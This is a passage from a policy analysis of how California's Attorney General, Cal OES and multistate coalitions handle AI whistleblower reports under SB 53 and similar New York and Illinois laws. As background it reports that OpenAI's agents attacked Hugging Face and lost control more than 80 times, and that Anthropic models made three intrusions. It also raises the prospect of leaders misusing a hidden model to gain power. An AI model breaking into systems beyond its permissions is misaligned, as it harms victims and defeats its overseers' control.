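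The size of a case may matter too. In *For-Profit Public Enforcement* (2014), the law professors Margaret Lemos and Max Minzner argue that government lawyers have reason to pursue large sums even when their agencies can't keep the money, because a big recovery is an easily understood sign of success. Bonta's office led a $17 billion settlement with Meta and had filed 92 lawsuits against the Trump administration by mid-September, according to KQED's *AG Rob Bonta Breaks Down California’s Legal Fights with Trump*. Next to these, a $1 million fine for a missing risk summary would attract little attention. An insider's report is more likely to interest an ambitious Attorney General if it could support a larger case.

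Elections can also affect when officials act. Siddhartha Bandyopadhyay and Bryan McCannon, in *The Effect of the Election of Prosecutors on Criminal Trials* (2014), found that North Carolina's elected prosecutors got a larger share of their convictions from jury trials when they faced re-election. Bonta's conduct only partly fits this pattern. He opened a formal investigation of OpenAI and served a subpoena before the election, but sued 13 days after it. If he had mainly wanted votes, he would have sued earlier, though he was so far ahead that he had little need for more.

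He had also planned to do more about AI well before the Hugging Face hack, though public alarm may have made the OpenAI case more urgent. In November 2025, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) described his plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

Public alarm pushes officials to act only on what the public knows about. Nobody outside the office sees a confidential report, so the Attorney General faces no political consequences for not acting on it. The employee can't safely create public pressure by going to a newspaper, but a company can pressure the office effectively in private.

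### Campaign money

AI companies gave Bonta's campaign little, at least directly. CalMatters' *Direct Contributions*, which covers state filings up to July 28, 2026, shows that Bonta had raised $2.74 million and Gates $1.13 million. Bonta's five largest donors were all union committees. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta are not among the donors who gave him $9,000 or more.

Some of the clearest AI-linked gifts to Bonta came from people who worry about AI safety. A committee sponsored by Encode, which also co-sponsored SB 53, gave $19,600, the maximum for the primary and general elections combined. Jan Leike and a William Saunders each gave the same amount. Leike led Anthropic's Alignment Science team until May, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. Saunders may be the former OpenAI researcher who told the Senate about equity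 clawbacks, but the donor list does not show employers. The three gifts make up about 2% of what Bonta raised. If they influenced him at all, they probably made him more willing to enforce SB 53.

Investors and executives gave too. Ron Conway, a venture capitalist, contributed $17,100. A filing in Transparency USA's *Contribution Details* shows that Anthropic's chief product officer, Michel Krieger, provided $803.02 of catering for a Bonta fundraiser in November 2025. The sum is trivial, but a senior executive at a company Bonta's office regulates was helping him raise money. On the other side, Palmer Luckey, who founded the military technology company Anduril, gave Gates $9,800.

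Outside groups can spend without limit, but by late July they had reported spending only about $23,000 in support of Bonta, none of it from AI industry committees. Transparency USA's *Rob Bonta* lists $17.9 million in cash on hand. Filings from the last three months of the campaign could change these totals somewhat, but a candidate with that much money and an easy race did not need help from AI companies.

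The companies gave more to the national associations that help elect attorneys general. Moore (2026), in *AI Companies Are Funding the AGs Investigating Them*, counted more than $2 million in donations since the start of 2025 from technology companies that develop AI models. OpenAI gave the Democratic association $75,000 in April 2025, while Bonta was investigating its restructuring, and another $125,000 in March 2026. xAI gave the Democratic association $25,000 in May 2026, while suing Bonta and under investigation by him.

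Gifts like these can buy access. In *Lobbyists, Bearing Gifts, Pursue Attorneys General* (2014), Eric Lipton of the New York Times described how a lawyer for an energy drink company approached Missouri's attorney general about an investigation at a fundraising event held by the Democratic association. The attorney general called his office, and by the end of the weekend he had told his staff to withdraw from the case. This shows how a private conversation at such an event can lead an attorney general to drop an investigation, though it doesn't prove that a donation bought the decision.

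No comparable evidence about Bonta and an AI company appears to be public. He sued OpenAI eight months after the company's last listed gift to the Democratic association. Meta gave the association $200,000 in April 2026 and had agreed to the $17 billion settlement by September.

The industry spends far more on the people who write the laws. Google, Meta and other technology interests supplied at least 20% of the contributions to outside groups active in California's 2026 legislative races (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026, *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle*). Route Fifty (2026) reported that Meta spent nearly $30 million to influence the state's politics in 2025. OpenAI gave $10 million to support a single ballot measure that had not qualified, according to *November 2026 Pending & Circulating Ballot*, published by the FPPC, the state's campaign finance regulator. That is more than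 three and a half times what Bonta had raised by July.

Legislators approve the Attorney General's budget and decide whether to strengthen SB 53, though they can't order the office to drop a case. The industry could therefore weaken enforcement by influencing legislators, without giving Bonta anything. Its spending hasn't been shown to have had this effect, and some of the money came from people who want stricter rules.

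### Keeping companies in California

There is better evidence that Attorney General Bonta wants AI companies to stay in California. When he accepted OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, he listed "a commitment that OpenAI will remain right here in California" among the concessions he had won, alongside safety and the protection of charitable assets. The month before, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving the state because of opposition to the restructuring, though the company said it had no plans to leave.

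Bonta also had a legal reason to want the company in California, since he can supervise a charity more easily when it is in the state. But when an official presents a company's location as a public benefit, the company can pressure him by threatening to leave.

Taxes add to the pressure. California collects much of its income tax from a small number of very high earners, so the state gains revenue when employees of a successful AI company sell their shares. This probably matters more to the governor, who has to propose a balanced budget, than to the Attorney General. There is no public evidence that concern about jobs or taxes has stopped an AI investigation, and OpenAI's commitment to stay in the state did not protect it from a lawsuit a year later.

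### How the office has treated OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

If Bonta chose which companies to pursue for political reasons, he would probably be toughest on those with the fewest allies among Democrats. The table compares three companies, with donations up to mid-2026 as Moore reported them.

| Company | Public action by Bonta's office | Main known conduct | Gifts to attorney general associations |
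|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Restructuring agreement, investigation, subpoenas and lawsuit | The Hugging Face hack and more than 80 losses of control | $200,000 to the Democratic one, $75,000 to the Republican one |
| Anthropic | A statement that the office was looking closely | Three intrusions by its models, which it disclosed | $250,000 to the Republican one |
| xAI | Cease-and-desist letter and investigation | Sexualized images that people made with Grok | $25,000 to the Democratic one |

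xAI would be the most attractive political target for a California Democrat. Its founder, Elon Musk, spent heavily to elect Trump in 2024, and the company sued Bonta over the state's training data law. Bonta acted quickly, sending his letter in January 2026, within weeks of the first wave of reports about the images. But his office does not appear to have sued xAI since, while it took OpenAI to court about four months after the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI had given the Democratic association eight times as much as xAI.

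The strength of the evidence explains this better. OpenAI's agents had attacked an identifiable victim, and OpenAI's alleged failure to answer the subpoenas properly gave Bonta another reason to sue.

It is harder to tell whether politics has affected Bonta's treatment of Anthropic. The California Attorney General's Office said in the autumn that it was monitoring the whole industry's compliance, but it has announced no formal investigation of Anthropic. Bonta may think that three self-reported intrusions make a weaker case than the one against OpenAI. Krieger's catering and Leike's donation might suggest favoritism, but Anthropic gave $250,000 to the Republican association and nothing to the Democratic one, which gives Bonta less reason to favor it.

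So the strength of the evidence against each company explains the pattern somewhat better than political favoritism does, but three companies are too few to be confident. Publicity could also explain much of it, because the Hugging Face hack was both the strongest case and the most famous. It would be a better test if an insider gave the office equally strong evidence against a company the public still trusted.

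### Cal OES and the next governor

The governor can dismiss the director of Cal OES at any time but can't dismiss the Attorney General, whom voters elect separately. This makes Cal OES the less independent recipient if an insider accuses a chief executive who is close to the governor.

Political influence on Cal OES would also be harder to detect, because the office does not file lawsuits that the public can read. When the office decided that the Hugging Face hack was not reportable, its officials may have felt little pressure to interpret the law broadly, because Newsom's administration had helped negotiate its narrow final text. This is an inference, and there is no public evidence that Newsom told them what to decide.

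Becerra, also a Democrat, will become governor on January 4, 2027. He beat the Republican Steve Hilton with nearly 60% of the vote, according to Bradley and Fortin-Caldera's *Xavier Becerra elected as California's next governor, AP projects* (2026). CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026) reported that in September neither candidate would commit to firm AI safety policies, including two requirements that Newsom had just called for.

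Becerra became much more definite after he won. In a statement in Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), he promised safety standards, independent verification, "full incident reporting" and a shutdown power. He said AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety". He left open the possibility of changes, adding that he would "calibrate further where the evidence says we need to".

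The AI industry and its employees put far more money into Xavier Becerra's race for governor than into Bonta's race. Anthropic employees gave Becerra at least $255,000 after the June primary, and Meta gave $245,000 to a committee supporting him, according to Mission Local (2026). Conway and members of his family gave more than $235,000, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech billionaires line up behind Xavier Becerra in California governor race*.

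These donors don't all want the same thing. Many Anthropic employees support stricter safety rules, while Meta has fought state regulation. Some donors may have wanted to be on good terms with the winner. Uber gave $1 million to the same pro-Becerra committee, although Becerra had sued the company as Attorney General. His November promises suggest the money has not made him reluctant to regulate AI companies, but he has not yet had to act against one that supported him.

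Becerra could show how serious he is without waiting for a new law by ordering Cal OES in January to adopt stricter procedures for employees' reports and companies' summaries. He may also gain influence over the Attorney General's office. If Bonta left for another post before his term ended, Becerra would nominate his replacement, subject to the Legislature's approval. He would then have chosen the heads of both agencies that receive reports under SB 53.

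## Coalitions of state attorneys general

State attorneys general often investigate large companies together, because one company's conduct can break similar consumer protection laws in many states. A coalition could help an insider if California's Attorney General were slow to act on her report. But coalitions' work on AI has mostly concerned children and consumers, and SB 53 does not clearly let California share an employee's report with another state.

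### How joint action works

Attorneys general join a coalition voluntarily and can leave at any time. Each still acts under their own state's law. One or a few offices lead the coalition, drafting the demands, negotiating with the company's lawyers and recruiting other states, often through the National Association of Attorneys General.

The offices normally sign a common-interest agreement, promising to keep what they share confidential. A lawyer in one state can then send a legal analysis to a lawyer in another without losing the right to withhold it from the company. However, the California Court of Appeal held in *OXY Resources v. Superior Court* (2004) that such agreements only preserve existing privileges, so signing one can't make an ordinary document secret.

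The lead state can serve one subpoena and arrange for the others to see the response, or several states can serve parallel subpoenas, which make similar demands under different laws. The offices can put the documents in a shared database and split the cost of experts. The investigation may end with a joint letter, which has no legal force, or with a lawsuit or settlement.

An insider helped start one of the largest of these investigations. In autumn 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, revealed internal research on how Instagram affected teenagers. That November, a bipartisan group of attorneys general, including California's, announced an investigation of the company, by then called Meta. In October 2023, 33 states sued it together in federal court, and nine more attorneys general sued separately. Haugen had given documents to the Wall Street Journal as well as to federal officials,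 but SB 53 would not protect an AI employee who went to a newspaper.

### The record on AI

The table lists the main joint actions on AI since 2025. Some of the totals include attorneys general from US territories and the District of Columbia.

| Date | Attorneys general | Action |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 40 | Letter asking Congress to reject a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws |
| August 2025 | 44 | Letter warning AI companies about chatbots that harm children |
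| November 2025 | 36 | Letter asking Congress not to preempt state AI laws |
| December 2025 | 42 | Letter to AI companies about chatbots that flatter users or encourage delusions |
| June 2026 | 42 | Subpoena to OpenAI about its effects on users |
| August 2026 | 15 | Letter to OpenAI about the Hugging Face hack |
| November 2026 | 42 | Opposition to Character.AI's sale of chat data |

The attorneys general got what they asked for in both letters to Congress. The Senate removed the moratorium in July 2025, and Congress left preemption out of that December's defense bill. Many other groups had lobbied for the same things, so the attorneys general can take only part of the credit. The effect of their letters to companies is even harder to judge. Several companies added protections for teenagers in late 2025, but grieving parents were also suing them.

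In November 2026 the coalition objected to a plan by Character.AI, which runs role-playing chatbots, to auction its platform and users' private conversations. The data came from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). The auction was scheduled for December 1, and it is not yet clear whether the objection changed the sale.

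The August 2026 letter came closest to joint action on catastrophic risk. The 15 states that signed it, led by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), told OpenAI that its inability to control its products might pose "an imminent risk of substantial and irreparable harm". They also told the company to preserve its records, including any internal complaints about how it tested models, and warned that a court could punish it if it didn't. That demand would help an employee whose managers had ignored their warnings, because it makes those warnings harder to delete.

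Even this letter relied on ordinary law, describing only consumer protection and data privacy statutes. No coalition appears to have acted on the possibility that a company's leaders will misuse a model to gain power. Every attorney general can sue a company for deceiving its customers, but they have no comparable law to use against a chief executive who deceives the board.

### Other states' subpoenas to OpenAI

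At least two other states subpoenaed OpenAI in 2026. New York served the first subpoena on June 12 on behalf of 42 attorneys general, according to Bernama's *OpenAI Being Investigated By Coalition Of 42 US State Attorneys General* (2026). It covered advertising, health data, minors and older users. Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026) reported that it also covered deep learning models and internal policies. Those last two topics could produce documents about safety, although the investigation began a month before the Hugging Face hack. The Innovation Attorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, a lawyer's blog post, calls the investigation the broadest coordinated legal action that states have taken against an AI company.

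Alabama issued its subpoena on August 20, after signing the Iowa letter, and gave OpenAI until September 14 to answer, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. The subpoena (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007*, 2026) demands documents on any other intrusion by an OpenAI model, regardless of when it happened. None of the requests mentions harm to people in Alabama, so OpenAI could object that the state is investigating conduct outside its authority.

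There is no public sign that either state coordinated with California over the hack. California did not sign the Iowa letter, which only Republicans signed, according to KQ2's *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The California Attorney General's Office described its September subpoena as part of its own investigation, and it sued in November with no other state as co-plaintiff. It is unclear whether California belongs to the June coalition. The offices rarely publish common-interest agreements, so they could be sharing information privately.

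### What a coalition could add to an insider's warning

A coalition would help California most by adding staff. The Attorney General's eight SB 53 positions would be a small team for a case against a frontier developer. If three large states each lent two lawyers and shared the cost of an engineer, they could examine far more training records than California could alone.

Other states have different powers. Delaware's attorney general is better placed than California's to challenge the conduct of a Delaware company's directors. Prosecutors in a state that hosts a company's data center could seek a warrant to search it if they suspected a crime. From 2027, a single false statement about catastrophic risk could violate frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, although the maximum fines for a first violation in all three would total only $3 million.

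A coalition also gives an insider some protection if one attorney general is reluctant to act. Bonta might hesitate to pursue a company that he wants to keep in California, but Iowa's attorney general doesn't have that reason to hesitate. After the Hugging Face hack, the 15 Republicans made public demands on August 3, about a month before news broke of Bonta's formal investigation. Other states can therefore act publicly without waiting for California. Bonta's office says it was involved from the start, so the timing doesn't show that he was reluctant.

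A joint letter also attracts national attention, particularly when attorneys general from both parties sign it, because the company can't easily dismiss it as partisan. That attention is less useful when the evidence is secret, because a coalition can't publicize a report about a chief executive's hidden model without alerting her and perhaps revealing who reported it.

### The costs of acting together

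Coalitions can send letters quickly but tend to be slow to sue. The Iowa group wrote to OpenAI 13 days after the company admitted its models' role in the hack. The Meta coalition sued 23 months after announcing its investigation. California, acting alone, sued OpenAI 47 days after serving its September subpoena. If an insider believes that executives are currently using a dangerous model, two years is too long to wait for 33 offices to agree on a complaint.

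Sharing a report with other states also increases the risk of leaks. A source described New York's subpoena to Reuters on the day OpenAI received it, and the Wall Street Journal saw a copy. The source may have worked for OpenAI, not for a state, but each additional office adds people who could leak a report. Each office is also subject to a different public records law, has its own political allies, and is led by an official who may use the information differently. If California shared an evaluator's concerns with another state, that state might respond as Alabama did, by demanding the names of everyone at the company who had raised a safety concern.

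Coalition members may also agree only on the mildest demand. The Iowa letter asked OpenAI to stop only the tests that prompt models to carry out complex attacks, until it could show it could run them safely. The signatories may have settled on this as a compromise, or they may have thought a narrow demand more reasonable.

California can also get a large settlement without joining a coalition. In November 2022, 40 states settled with Google over location tracking for $391.5 million, an average of about $9.8 million each. California settled separately the next year for $93 million. This comparison overstates the advantage of settling alone, because California has far more residents than the average state.

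### Whether California may share an employee's report

SB 53 lists "appropriate state agencies" among the officials who may receive a covered employee's report, but it does not mention other states. The phrase most naturally means California's own agencies, because California statutes normally use "state agency" in that sense and legislators could easily have named officials such as New York's attorney general if they had wanted to include them.

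The Attorney General could reasonably reply, as with the internal-use summaries, that permission to share with some officials does not forbid sharing with others. California's public records law also lets an agency give an exempt document to another government agency without losing the exemption, if the recipient agrees to keep it confidential. But a court could decide that a specific list of recipients excludes everyone else, and the employee would suffer most if the Attorney General were wrong. The cautious course is to get her consent before sending her report out of state.

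California has safer ways to cooperate:

- It can subpoena the company's records and share any evidence of unlawful activity in confidence.
- It can suggest a question without explaining why. For example, it could advise New York to request access records for every unreleased model.
- It can refer other states to its annual summary of covered employee reports, whose totals may reveal a pattern but will not support a subpoena.

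The employee could also send the report to another state herself. She would then control its contents, but her legal protection would depend on what she reported and where she worked.

### The channels in New York and Illinois

Frontier AI laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. Their main definitions closely follow SB 53's, so a leadership power grab that falls outside California's definition of catastrophic risk will usually fall outside theirs too. Their reporting channels differ more from SB 53's than their definitions do.

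| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| State recipients of employee reports that the AI law protects | Attorney General | None | Attorney General and the state emergency agency |
| Recipient of the public's incident reports | Cal OES | Department of Financial Services | State emergency agency |
| Usual deadline for companies to report incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
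| Can an employee sue over retaliation under the AI law? | Yes | No | Apparently not |

An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have stopped companies from firing employees who flagged risks, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final law has no whistleblower section. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine frontier AI frameworks and finds only one other without such protection, a set of voluntary company commitments. People who work in New York can still rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which covers some reports of danger as well as reports of violations.

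Illinois protects covered employees who report to either its attorney general or its emergency agency, whereas California's SB 53 leaves Cal OES off its list of protected recipients. This difference is more important than the one described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), which says Illinois went beyond California by requiring an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates. SB 53 already requires one.

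Illinois may also be better able to check an insider's claim. As in California, companies must send the Illinois emergency agency summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires both the agency and the attorney general to limit access to these summaries to staff who need them, which implies that the attorney general's staff can read them. They could compare the insider's claim with the company's summary, whereas California's Attorney General might first have to persuade Cal OES to share the summary.

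The Illinois act also has two weaknesses. It expressly creates no private right to sue, so an employee who suffers retaliation would have to use the state's older Whistleblower Act. Its public records exemption covers employee reports "made under Section 30", but employees make them under Section 20, and Section 30 concerns how the act fits with other laws. A court would probably treat this as a drafting error, but legislators should correct it before employees start sending reports.

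An employee in California can use part of both New York's and Illinois's reporting systems. New York must create a way for "a member of the public" to report a critical safety incident, according to the text IRMI reproduces, and Illinois must do the same. Neither provision requires the person to live in the state. However, Illinois officials don't have to review public reports, and neither channel is meant for a danger that has not yet led to an incident.

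Protection against retaliation is less certain for a San Francisco engineer who reports to Illinois officials. The Illinois act does not say that a covered employee must work in Illinois. But in *Avery v. State Farm* (2005), the Illinois Supreme Court held that the state's laws do not normally apply to events outside the state. If a San Francisco company fired the engineer for her report, an Illinois court would probably not apply the act.

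California's general whistleblower law should help her more. It protects reports to "a government or law enforcement agency" and does not require that the agency be Californian. If she told Illinois's attorney general that her company had broken SB 53, she would probably be protected. Protection would be less certain if she reported only a breach of Illinois law, because a court would have to decide whether California's law covers violations of another state's statute.

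If the insider had only a danger to report, neither California law would clearly protect her for calling the attorney general of New York or Illinois. She should take that warning to California's Attorney General instead.
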